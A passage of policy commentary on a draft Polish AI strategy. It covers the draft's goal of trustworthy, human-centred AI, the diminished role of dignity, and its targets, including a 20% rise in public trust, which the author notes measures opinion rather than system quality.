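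The draft keeps the aim of human-centred, trustworthy AI. This is the last of its five goals, with the addition that such AI should improve people's quality of life, and trustworthy AI is also part of its vision for Poland. Dignity is less prominent than before. It is absent from the vision and the goals, and appears in the ministry's justification only where the ministry recalls the aim of the 2020 policy. Instead, the drafters appeal to the OECD's 2019 principles, which include human rights, fairness and privacy.

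The fifth goal has three targets: a rise of at least 20% in public trust in AI, a public tool against disinformation, and attention to the needs of excluded people in every AI system that public administration uses. The trust target measures public opinion, not the quality of the systems, so trust could rise because AI has become safer or simply because people have grown used to it.
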